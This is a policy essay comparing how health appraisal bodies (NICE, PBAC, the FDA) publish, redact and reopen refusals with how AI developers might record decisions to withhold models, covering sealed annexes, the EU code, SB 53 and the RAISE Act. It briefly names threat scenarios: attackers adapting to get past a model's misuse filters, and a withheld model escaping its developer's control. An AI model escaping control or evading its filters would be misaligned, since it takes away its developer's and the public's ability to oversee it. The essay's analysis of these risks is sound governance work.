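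Discounts may also be replacing managed access. In *Trends in Uncertainties and Outcomes* (Paul, Wakefield and colleagues, 2025), several of the same NICE researchers reported that entries to the Cancer Drugs Fund had declined since a peak between 2017 and 2019, as the NHS became more flexible about price deals. *NICE's new methods*, by contrast, criticises managed access for having become the intended norm for promising treatments whose value is not yet proven. Both can be true, because NICE may prefer managed access to refusal and a discount to managed access.

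A developer worried about dangerous misuse can't offset its remaining doubts by cutting the price. If half of its questions were still open when a conditional release ended, it would have to extend the trial, restrict the model or accept the risk. It should therefore expect many more failures at exit than the Cancer Drugs Fund has had. If its conditional releases almost always became permanent, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that the exit decision was real.

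### Data that do not answer the question

After a research-only decision, the study may never take place. Managed access addresses this weakness through an agreement under which the company has to pay for the study. But someone still has to design a study that answers the committee's question, and the designs have often failed to do this.

In the best-known British failure, which predates the current system, the NHS agreed to supply several drugs for multiple sclerosis and to adjust their prices as results came in, so that they would cost no more than £36,000 per QALY. Claxton and colleagues explain that the study had no control group, which made it difficult to tell how well the drugs worked. Medicare, the public insurance programme in the United States, similarly did not get the survival data it needed from a registry of patients with implanted defibrillators.

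Data collection for the Cancer Drugs Fund has similar gaps. Trigg and colleagues compared 39 agreements with the 108 key uncertainties that NICE's committees had identified. Only 17 agreements covered all of the committee's uncertainties, and one, the first in the reformed fund, covered none. The most common uncertainty was how long patients would survive, which an agreement lasting a few years can only partly resolve.

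Even relevant data may go unused. The NHS keeps a national record of cancer treatment, which shows how long patients on a new drug survive and how long they keep taking it. Claire, Adam and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* that NICE reviews rarely used these data in the economic model, even where it might have been feasible. When analysts added the data to the models for a set of past appraisals, they found that patients in ordinary care often died sooner than those in the trials. The cost per QALY rose by at least 20% in five cases, including one where it rose by 199%. The analysts judged that the new figures would probably have influenced 5 of the 11 decisions. They had looked for drugs whose results in ordinary care differed from those in the trials, so the proportion among all drugs is probably lower.

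The data usually covered only patients taking the new drug, so the analysts had to assume that its advantage over the comparator was the same as in the trial. An AI developer's logs have the same limitation, because they record what people did with the model but not what they would have done without it. To test whether defenders benefit, a developer could vet a large group of them, give a random half access two months early, and compare how quickly the two halves repair their software. It would have to do this before the general release.

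### Taking away something people already use

If a capability on conditional release fails to meet its exit conditions, access should end, but an approval is harder to reverse than a refusal. Claxton and colleagues concluded that NICE could not credibly threaten to remove a treatment just because nobody had done the promised research, since this would punish patients for somebody else's failure.

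Managed access doesn't fully solve the problem. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* says that if NICE turns a medicine down at the end of managed access, patients already taking it may continue until they and their doctor decide to stop. In one appraisal, NICE promised that even people who started treatment during the evaluation would keep it, whatever the result. Lumanity's *Patients to have interim access to cutting edge treatments on the NHS* explains that under the proposals for the Innovative Medicines Fund, the company would have had to pay for these patients.

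This compromise is humane, and it works because keeping a patient on a poor-value drug mostly just costs money. It would not work for an AI model whose safeguards have failed, because the existing users may include the people who are misusing it. The developer has to cut off at least every user it has not vetted, including businesses that have built products on the model and done nothing wrong.

Those businesses will object, and the developer will lose revenue if it acts on its monitoring team's findings. It can make withdrawal easier by putting an end date in the contract, so that access stops unless the developer renews it, and by keeping an older model as a fallback. It should also decide before release which results would lead to withdrawal and who can order it. In the worked example, releasing with monitoring was the best choice only because the loss from a failure was 10. If arguments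 with customers delay the withdrawal until the loss passes 20, the developer would have done better to test the model first.

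## Writing and publishing the reasons

A business that loses access to a model will want to know why, and so will a security team that was never given access. Health appraisal bodies publish their reasons in a fairly fixed order, so anyone who has read one refusal can find the same information in the next. AI developers could use much the same order in a decision record.

### The parts of a published refusal

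NICE's guidance on a drug begins with the recommendation, which names the drug, the disease and the patients. It then gives short explanations of what the recommendation means in practice and why the committee made it. The next part gives details of the drug and its price, and the last covers the committee's discussion of each disputed point in turn. A busy doctor can stop after the first page and leave the discussion to readers who will study it, such as the company's economists.

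Suppose NICE refuses the drug in the earlier example, which costs £12,000 more per patient than its comparator. The company believes the drug keeps working for life and adds 0.4 QALYs, at £30,000 per QALY. The committee thinks the effect probably wears off after a few years, so it prefers an estimate of 0.3 QALYs, which raises the cost to £40,000 per QALY.

In a good refusal, the committee gives both figures and identifies the assumption that explains the difference. It also says why it chose the lower estimate, perhaps because the trial followed patients for only two years, and states that nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts. The company can then see that following the same patients for longer might change the decision, but another two-year trial wouldn't.

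An AI developer's staff can disagree in the same way. Suppose people send a model 10,000 dangerous requests a day. The product team believes the filters stop 99% of them, so 100 get through. The safety team expects attackers to adapt until the filters stop only 95%, which would let 500 through. If the developer records only that "safeguards were inadequate", outsiders can't tell that the decision depended on how quickly attackers learn.

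Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) advises the health minister on which medicines the government should subsidise. It explains its decisions, including refusals, in public summary documents, which are publishable versions of its minutes. A typical document covers the company's request, the comparator, the clinical evidence, the economic model, the likely cost to the government and the committee's conclusion. The company can add a comment at the end. In an AI developer's record, the equivalent would be a short, unedited statement by whoever argued for release.

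Published refusals are also more useful if people can search them. NICE's spreadsheet lists the technology, disease, year, appraisal process and type of recommendation for every decision. A developer with a dozen restrictions could keep a similar list on one page, so customers wouldn't have to look through old product announcements.

### Comments before and after the decision

NICE invites comments on its draft refusals, whereas PBAC collects comments before it meets. *Procedure guidance for listing medicines on the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme* (Australian Department of Health and Aged Care, 2020, last updated September 2025) sets out PBAC's timetable.

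PBAC publishes its agenda 14 weeks before the meeting, and the public can then comment for about eight weeks. The company has a week to respond to the evaluators' commentary on its submission. It later responds to the advice of PBAC's subcommittees, a week before the meeting.

The company hears the result within about a week of the meeting. PBAC publishes the outcome and a summary of its reasons after about six weeks. After ten weeks the company receives a draft of the public summary document and has a week to request redactions. The final document appears 16 weeks after the meeting if PBAC recommended the medicine or had refused it before. It appears after 18 weeks for a first refusal or a deferral.

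NICE's order is better for testing the reasoning, because commenters can respond to the argument the committee intends to rely on. In Australia the company can challenge the evaluators' critique, but the public has to comment without knowing what will persuade the committee. PBAC's practice of publishing a short explanation first and a full one later would suit AI developers, who often have to announce a restriction before they have finished writing up the tests. They would need to set a date for the full version, or they may never publish it.

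A developer withholding a new model can consult on a draft without putting anyone in danger, because the model stays unavailable in the meantime, but the people waiting for it may have to wait longer. A developer withdrawing a model that people already use may have to act first and ask for comments afterwards. In both cases, would-be users can correct the developer's estimate of the benefit lost, and outside researchers can point out if a free tool already has the dangerous capability. Customers may also use the consultation to lobby for access, so the developer should publish its replies to the main comments.

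### Who has to justify a redaction

PBAC's files contain a lot of confidential material. Committee members and outside evaluators sign deeds of confidentiality, and Australian law makes improper disclosure an offence. But a company can't assume its submission will remain secret, because the contents may be sought through freedom of information requests or by Parliament. When the company receives PBAC's draft summary, it must ask the department for any redactions it wants.

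Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* that the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, requires companies to justify each redaction they propose on commercial grounds, and that the agency makes the final decision. Gabriela Lenarczyk, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, told Craven that American companies could likewise identify the page and line of each proposed redaction and explain why the text is a trade secret or confidential commercial information. Lenarczyk and colleagues also recommend a short neutral summary whenever redactions make a document unreadable.

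These rules work because a company requests secrecy and a separate body decides whether to grant it. An AI developer that withholds its own model has both roles. It should at least leave redactions to someone who had no part in the decision to withhold the model, preferably someone outside the company.

### What happened when refusals stayed secret

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medicine, so it bases refusals on matters such as safety and effectiveness, not price. When it can't approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which describes the deficiencies and may recommend ways to fix them. The FDA long treated most of these letters as confidential, at least until it approved the drug, so the public had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

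An FDA task force suggested publishing the letters in 2010. Industry objected that they contained confidential business information, and the FDA did nothing. Morrison, who heads the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, recounts in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* that a later commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, spoke in favour of publication but decided against it. Gottlieb explained afterwards that the obstacle was the number of staff needed to redact the letters, not industry's objections.

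Under this system, only the FDA could compare the letters with what companies told the public. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency did so in a 2015 study in the BMJ. They examined 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013, 48 for new drug applications and 13 for biological products (Karst and Torrente, 2015, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*). The letters gave 687 reasons for refusal, about 11 each. The companies' press releases reflected only 93 of them, or about 14%.

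Companies issued no press release for 18% of the FDA's complete response letters, according to The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason* (2015). BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reports that 21% of the press releases contained nothing that matched the letter.

The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites the same research as finding that companies did not mention 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy, so they were leaving out more than trivial reasons. The 14% figure could still be a little unfair to them, because a press release that gave the two main reasons out of 11 would score only 18%, even if the other nine were trivial.

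The FDA also sends "refuse-to-file" letters when an application is too incomplete to review, and companies disclosed even less about these. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers 103 such letters from 2008 to 2017. Companies disclosed the existence of 16 letters and revealed 35 of the 644 reasons (5%), even counting partial mentions. No company published a full letter. The FDA posted 29 of the letters after approving the drugs, typically almost three years after sending them.

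Companies whose shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 refuse-to-file letters. Private companies disclosed one of their 35, and that company was preparing to go public. Investors seem to have been the main audience for these disclosures. They might push AI developers towards disclosure too, but they will mostly ask how a restriction affects revenue, and readers worried about safety need to know more.

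### The FDA's unsteady move to publication

In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters, all about products it had since approved, into a single database. Eglovitch (2025) notes in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that most were already public in the approval documents. The FDA made a larger change that September, when it released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly. In *Complete Response Letters*, the FDA says it redacts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and argues that the letters help other companies avoid common mistakes.

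At least one company changed what it disclosed. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that in February 2026 the drug company Disc published the FDA's letter refusing its drug bitopertin when it announced the refusal. A company gains little from a selective press release if the agency will publish the letter anyway.

In April 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA over the policy on behalf of a drug company it did not name. The firm asked the agency to involve companies more and to redact all confidential information. The FDA suspended publication. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the pause in July, then posted 14 new letters within days.

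On 2 October the FDA committed to being "as forthcoming as possible" about the science behind its decisions. Six weeks later it appeared to have paused publication of its complete response letters again, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

The FDA's legal authority to publish letters about unapproved drugs is also in dispute. The lawyer Eva Temkin argues in RAPS's *Expert* that publishing them breaks the agency's own regulations. The FDA has proposed a rule that would expand its power to publish and has asked Congress for explicit authority.

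AI developers can avoid Gottlieb's problem. The FDA has to redact its letters because its staff write them for the company alone and include everything the company needs. A developer that plans from the start to publish can write a separate public version while the facts are fresh. It is harder to avoid repeating the stop-start history since 2025, because a developer's promise to publish can also lapse when its leadership changes. A commitment in a contract or a published policy would at least make a lapse visible.

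### A reason too dangerous to publish

Redaction is harder when the reason for withholding an AI capability would itself help attackers, as happened with cryptography in December 2026.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

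The companies restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. That part of the statement is a non-deployment decision, and it is unusual because it applies to internal models as well as commercial ones.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now. Whether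 a finding affects systems in use is a sensible test for how much to publish, and a developer could write it into its policy before the next discovery.

The December statement is very clear about what readers should do. It advises organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, new methods built on different mathematics that do not share the weaknesses. Organisations can follow this advice without knowing which algorithm is affected. The two companies are bringing forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is modest evidence that they take the problem seriously, since few companies would rush such a large job over a weakness they thought trivial.

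The statement is weaker on things that look safe to publish. The companies do not say how many people can see the findings, whether any independent cryptographer has confirmed them, when they will say more, or what event would end the restrictions. They write that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. The dates could suggest how hard the discoveries were to make, which may be a good reason to withhold them, but the companies could have said so.

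Partial disclosure harmed, among others, people who could not tell whether the news concerned them. Bitcoin's signatures rely on elliptic-curve mathematics, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies did not say whether the flaws affect it.

Government messages made matters worse. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA separately described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the week's conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Both messages could be true if the weaknesses are severe but hard to exploit soon. A public summary should therefore give severity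 and timing separately, and everyone who knows the secret should use the same wording.

### A record in three layers

A developer in this position can write one record in three layers. The first is a public summary. The second is a fuller version that regulators and auditors read under confidentiality terms like those that PBAC's evaluators sign. The third, a sealed annex that only named people can open, holds the most dangerous details.

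| Layer | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| Public summary | What the developer withholds, from whom, for how long, and whether its own staff may use it |
| | Who decided, and when |
| | The type of harm, how severe it is and how soon it could happen |
| | The kind of evidence and how strong it is, including evidence against the decision |
| | The benefit lost, and what affected people should do meanwhile |
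| | What would reopen the decision, and the date of the next update |
| | A list of the subjects left out, with the ground for each omission |
| Fuller version | Test methods and results, including failures |
| | Estimates of harm and benefit, with the assumptions the developer preferred and those it rejected |
| | Objections from staff and outside experts, with replies |
| | A justification for each item missing from the public summary |
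| Sealed annex | Working attacks, dangerous instructions, details of unrepaired flaws and trade secrets |
| | Who may open the annex, a log of who has done so, and a date for reviewing whether it must stay sealed |

In the cryptography case, the fuller version would name the affected algorithms and estimate how much weaker they now are. It would also record which models can find the weaknesses without help and whether anyone outside the two companies has reproduced the results. The attack methods would go in the annex.

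Each fact belongs in the most public layer where it would not do serious harm. For each sentence, the developer can ask what new things a capable attacker could do after reading it. Mythos Preview's score of 0.83 on CyberGym shows that the model is good at finding flaws but doesn't help readers find one, whereas a list of the flaws would. Reassurances need the same check, because attackers can rule out each algorithm that a developer declares safe.

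The developer should also label every omission to show whether the missing information is dangerous or commercially sensitive. It can withhold a figure that is commercially sensitive, but it should still state the type of reason for its decision. If Anthropic kept "Model 2" to itself because the model was too expensive to run, it could have said so without revealing the cost.

Some information needs to stay secret only for a limited time. Details of a software flaw can come out of the annex once users have installed the repair, but instructions for a biological weapon may have to stay there permanently. The cryptography findings fall between these cases, because an attacker who has stored old encrypted messages could still use the weaknesses to read them after everyone has moved to the new methods.

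Occasionally, revealing the decision would itself tell others that an attack is possible and encourage them to look for it. The developer can then delay even the public summary. It should still write all three layers on the day it decides, so that nobody composes the reasons afterwards, and give the regulator a date for publishing the summary.

### Can a sealed annex hide a weak case?

One objection is that the public can't tell an annex full of alarming evidence from one that is nearly empty. The companies in the study by Lurie and colleagues left out most of the FDA's reasons, even though few readers could have used them to harm anyone. An AI developer that is allowed to cite danger when withholding its reasons has an even better excuse. It could use the annex to hide a botched test, or a commercial decision that it wants to present as a sacrifice for safety.

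One partial remedy is to publish the argument even when some of the facts are secret. Suppose a developer writes that its model can break a widely used system, that nobody else is likely to manage this within a year, and that repairs will take six months. Readers have to take the first claim on trust, but they can challenge the other two and ask why the restriction should last longer than six months.

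Auditors can sometimes check the secret part without learning much about it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. An auditor might not even need the code, since they could generate new key pairs, give the developer only the public keys, and ask for the private keys. Correct answers would show that the attack works but reveal little about how.

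This doesn't work for a subtler result that speeds up an attack but still leaves it far too slow to run. A computer-checked proof can help, but according to the post, experts often still have to check that the theorem means what people think it means. In such cases, the auditor needs a cryptographer who is allowed to read the annex.

The developer can also publish a digital fingerprint of the annex on the day of the decision, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anybody alters a word. When the developer opens the annex, readers can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody has rewritten the reasons, although a match doesn't show that the reasons were good. Fingerprints rely on cryptography, so if the developer has just learned to break some cryptographic methods, it should choose one that it can't break.

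All of this depends on who reads the confidential layers. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult. The NSA has the expertise to judge the December findings, but it breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may want a weakness kept quiet. At least one reader of the fuller version should be an expert who gains nothing from the secrecy and is free to say publicly whether the evidence supports the decision.

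## What the law requires developers to write down

A developer that kept a record in this form would do much more than the law requires. The main rules for the largest models are the EU's code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under all three, a developer has to write a substantial report when it releases a model, but almost nothing when it decides not to release one. It still has to do some paperwork for a withheld model, especially if its own staff use the model.

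### The EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice or by showing that they comply in some other way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, which its drafters expected to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Full enforcement, including fines, begins in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

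Companies that sign the code must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead with developing, selling or using it. If the risks are too high, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The code's main document is the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the heading "Reasons for proceeding", the developer has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also has to describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced that decision. These requirements cover most of what a good decision record needs, but the code has no equivalent for decisions not to proceed. The report is due when the developer places the model on the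 market, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version. A developer that finds the risks unacceptable and doesn't place the model on the market therefore has no deadline for submitting one.

The developer must keep track of its "key decisions" on risk and show them to the AI Office on request. Refusing to release a model on safety grounds would surely count as one. However, the developer doesn't have to keep this material in one place and can compile it when the AI Office asks, so officials first have to know there is something to ask about.

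The retention rule has a similar gap. Developers must keep their documentation of a model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after placing the model on the market, so the period never starts for a model they keep off the market. The code sets no separate retention period for records of key decisions.

Developers have to document restrictions and withdrawals more fully than outright refusals. A developer that offers a model only to vetted users in the EU still has to produce a Model Report. Vetting is a safeguard under the code, so the report has to describe it and its limitations. If a developer withdraws a model because new evidence has undermined its original justification, it has to update the report and explain what changed.

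### EU duties before release

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that has signed the code must have its general safety framework in place within four weeks of that notification. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Officials can learn of a model from these documents long before its release, but neither document has to include the reasons for a later decision not to deploy it.

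It is less clear whether a developer that never plans to sell the model in Europe must notify the European Commission. The Commission writes in one answer that providers must notify it when developing such a model, and in another that they must notify it about models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that wanted to avoid the duty could rely on the second answer.

The Commission considers some internal use of a model to be placing it on the market. This applies if the developer needs the model for internal processes that either are essential to a product or service it provides to others or affect people's rights in the EU. Anthropic uses "Model 2" heavily inside the company, so it might have to write a Model Report for that model even though it doesn't sell it. But the Commission's interpretation isn't binding, and it would be hard to say when a coding assistant becomes essential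 to a product.

In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS considered how the Act applies to Claude Mythos Preview. CMS found it unclear whether the Act covers a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack systems there. It also thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market.

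The Commission took a broader view. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in April 2026 that Anthropic had committed to the code, and he described a duty to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. On that view, the code would cover a withheld model, but it still wouldn't require Anthropic to explain why it had withheld the model.

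Officials seem to have learned about Mythos mainly by asking. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes one who counted four or five meetings with Anthropic. In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier promised that the Commission would get access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had joined the organisations with access by June.

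### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new model. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but the developer doesn't have to explain the restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

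The California Legislature defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. By that definition, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview when it gave the model to its Project Glasswing partners. Restricted access therefore normally requires a public report, just as general availability does.

It is not always clear when the exception for evaluation applies. For example, Google owed a transparency report when it first gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted defenders if they were mainly using the model rather than evaluating it.

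If a model stays inside the company, no transparency report is required. But large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. For "Model 2", the summary would cover dangers such as the model escaping Anthropic's control. It wouldn't have to explain why Anthropic kept the model from customers.

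These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. They also cover only extreme harms, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They might therefore omit a model that made thousands of small break-ins easier.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that invented a catastrophic danger to explain a commercial delay would therefore be breaking the law. This rule usefully discourages false reasons, but because it doesn't penalize a company for giving no reason, it also gives a cautious legal department an argument for publishing none.

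The only retention period in SB 53 applies to redactions. If a developer redacts a document that the law requires it to publish, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule does not cover a voluntary announcement about a withheld model.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act becomes binding on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed amendments in March to align the act with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' requirements for transparency reports and safety frameworks as identical.

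The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also has the same definition of "deploy", the same five-year rule on redactions and a similar duty to submit summaries on internal use. Developers must send the summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

The main addition is a disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current one. Even a developer that never releases anything must file the statement and renew it every two years. The law requires the statement to include the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about its decisions.

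The statement must also contain any other information the office requires, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad. The office might therefore be able to ask for a list of withheld models without a new law, although a developer could challenge the demand as beyond the law's purpose.

### What a developer owes on a model it keeps to itself

A developer may have to document a serious incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in, even if the model involved is not on sale. Under the EU code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model and must keep the records for at least five years. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a similar break-in might not count there.

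The table lists the main documents for a large model that the developer uses internally but does not release, assuming the developer has signed the EU code and is subject to all three sets of rules.

| Rules | Document | When | For whom | Must it explain the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that the model has reached the computing threshold | Within two weeks | European Commission | No |
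| EU code | Record of key decisions | On request | AI Office | Probably |
| EU code | Serious incident report | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | No |
| California | Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Usually every three months | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| California | Critical incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services or, in an emergency, a suitable authority | No |
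| New York, from 2027 | Disclosure statement | Before developing the model, then every two years | Department of Financial Services | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Usually every three months | Department of Financial Services | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical incident report | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services or, in an emergency, a suitable authority | No |

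The Parliament Magazine reported that the White House had considered an executive order that would have the government vet models before release. Officials would then make some non-deployment decisions themselves, but they would publish their reasons only if the order also required it.

### The draft NIST template

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 300-1, a draft standard for documenting AI models, titled *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). The draft covers public documents about a model whether or not the model is publicly available, so a developer could fill in the template for a model it has withheld.

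The template has eight top-level fields, such as training, evaluation and governance, but none for a decision not to release. Only the field that identifies the model is compulsory. A more detailed version includes the release date and access methods, requires a decommissioning date if the developer has set one, and has room for procedures for retiring a model. The document would therefore record a withdrawal at least as a date, but a decision not to release would appear only as a missing release date, which could equally be an oversight.

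Amironesei and Dunietz also limit the standard to the model's architecture and learned parameters, leaving out the filters around it. They say they left documentation of whole AI systems for later work because it is less mature. But Anthropic paused its general releases because of weak filters, a reason the standard would not cover.

The draft lets anyone write a "profile", which extends the template for a particular purpose and can add compulsory fields. An industry body or a group of researchers could write one for non-deployment decisions without waiting for NIST. The profile would be voluntary, like the standard itself.

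### Adding the reason to an existing report

The largest gap in these rules is that a developer can use a powerful model internally for months without selling it to anyone, and never have to volunteer the reason to any official. The simplest fix would be to extend California's summaries on internal use. For each frontier model that its staff use extensively but that isn't generally available, the developer would state why access is restricted, what evidence supports that decision, and what would end the restriction. Commey has already proposed most of this content in the release memorandum.

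A duty based on internal use would have covered both Mythos Preview and "Model 2". An alternative is to change "Reasons for proceeding" in the EU code to "Reasons for proceeding or not proceeding", but that duty would probably apply only when a developer found a model's risks unacceptable under its own framework. It might have missed Mythos Preview, the best-known case of 2026, because Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold the model. The change may be possible at one of the regular reviews the code's drafters recommended, perhaps every two years.

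The law would put a small extra burden on developers for being careful, though a release already requires a much longer report. It is also hard to say when a delay becomes a decision not to deploy, because developers shelve many models for ordinary reasons. Limiting the duty to models in extensive internal use would avoid most of that problem, but it would miss a dangerous model that the developer had locked away and stopped using.

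Confidentiality is a harder problem. The state keeps these summaries secret, so the public would still learn nothing. If it published them, competitors would learn about unreleased products and thieves would learn which weights were most worth stealing. California could instead publish yearly totals for each type of reason, much as it must, starting in 2027, publish anonymised information about critical incidents. But the law covers so few companies that readers could often guess which one had withheld a model.

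## Reopening the decision

Even a well-explained decision not to deploy goes out of date. A reopening condition is an event, date or result, named in the decision record, that requires the organisation to review its decision. AI developers rarely write such conditions, but some health appraisal bodies have detailed rules for reconsidering a case. Australia's rules are the most elaborate of those described here.

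### Four ways back in Australia

The Australian government can't add a medicine to its Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme (PBS) unless the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) recommends it. PBS's *Not Recommended outcome for a PBAC Submission* explains that a refusal is not necessarily PBAC's final view. The company can apply again with new data or other changes to its proposal.

Any company whose submission is refused can use the standard re-entry route. PBAC may also nominate one of three faster routes, which the company may decline. According to PBS's *Procedures for submissions not recommended*, PBAC considers which issues remain and whether the medicine has "high added therapeutic value". To meet that criterion, the medicine must address a high and urgent unmet clinical need, and PBAC must expect it to be substantially more effective, or less toxic, than any alternative.

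Early re-entry and early resolution are for problems that PBAC thinks the company can easily fix. PBS's *Resubmission pathways* limits them to cases that need no new clinical data that PBAC would have to evaluate, and no changes to the economic model beyond those PBAC has specified. Facilitated resolution is for harder problems. The company attends a workshop with one or more PBAC members and then usually submits a revised economic model.

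The table combines these rules with the deadlines in PBS's *Lodging a submission for a resubmission pathway* and the rights of reply in PBS's *Resubmission requirements and procedures for consideration of resubmissions*. PBAC holds three main meetings a year, each at the end of a 17-week cycle.

| Route | Who can use it | Deadline | When PBAC decides | Company's chances to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
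| Standard re-entry | Any refused company | Start of any cycle | At that cycle's meeting | Up to two written replies and a hearing |
| Early re-entry | Easy problems, without high added value | Week 7 of the current or next cycle | At the next meeting | One written reply |
| Early resolution | Easy problems, with high added value | Week 7 of the current or next cycle | Normally before the main meeting | None |
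| Facilitated resolution | Harder problems, with high added value | Start of one of the next two cycles, after the workshop | At that cycle's meeting | Two written replies and a hearing |

Under the PBS calendar, companies have about a week after receiving the minutes to announce that they will use early re-entry or early resolution. Those that do give up some rights of reply, which is reasonable when PBAC has already told them exactly what to change.

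A company that wants to raise other issues, or to address only some of those PBAC named, is supposed to use standard re-entry. The health department checks early resubmissions for extra material and notifies the company within four weeks if it finds any. The company can then withdraw and start again through standard re-entry, or go ahead anyway, in which case PBAC's public summary document records that choice.

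An AI developer could divide its own reviews in a similar way. Suppose it withheld a model only because the filters were weak. If it has since improved the filters and changed nothing else, a short review of the filters should be enough. If it has also retrained the model or connected it to new tools, it needs to repeat the whole assessment.

### Scotland, Canada and England

Scotland has a simpler version. In January 2020 the Scottish Medicines Consortium introduced a fast track for companies that have changed only the price. Its *Guidance to submitting companies* (2024) allows a new or larger simple discount, or a cut in the list price that the company has confirmed with the Department of Health. The case then goes directly to the committee. In Canada, by contrast, repeated rounds of submission are not routine.

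NICE has no such set of routes and decides for itself whether to update its guidance, mainly by considering whether new evidence is likely to change the recommendation. It used to put review dates in much of its guidance but carried out relatively few of those reviews, according to *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026), a University of Sheffield report that NICE commissioned. The reviews were hard to prioritise over other work, and nobody could tell whether data from patient registries contained anything important without spending a lot of time analysing them. A review date is therefore of little use unless a particular person has the duty and the time to act on it.

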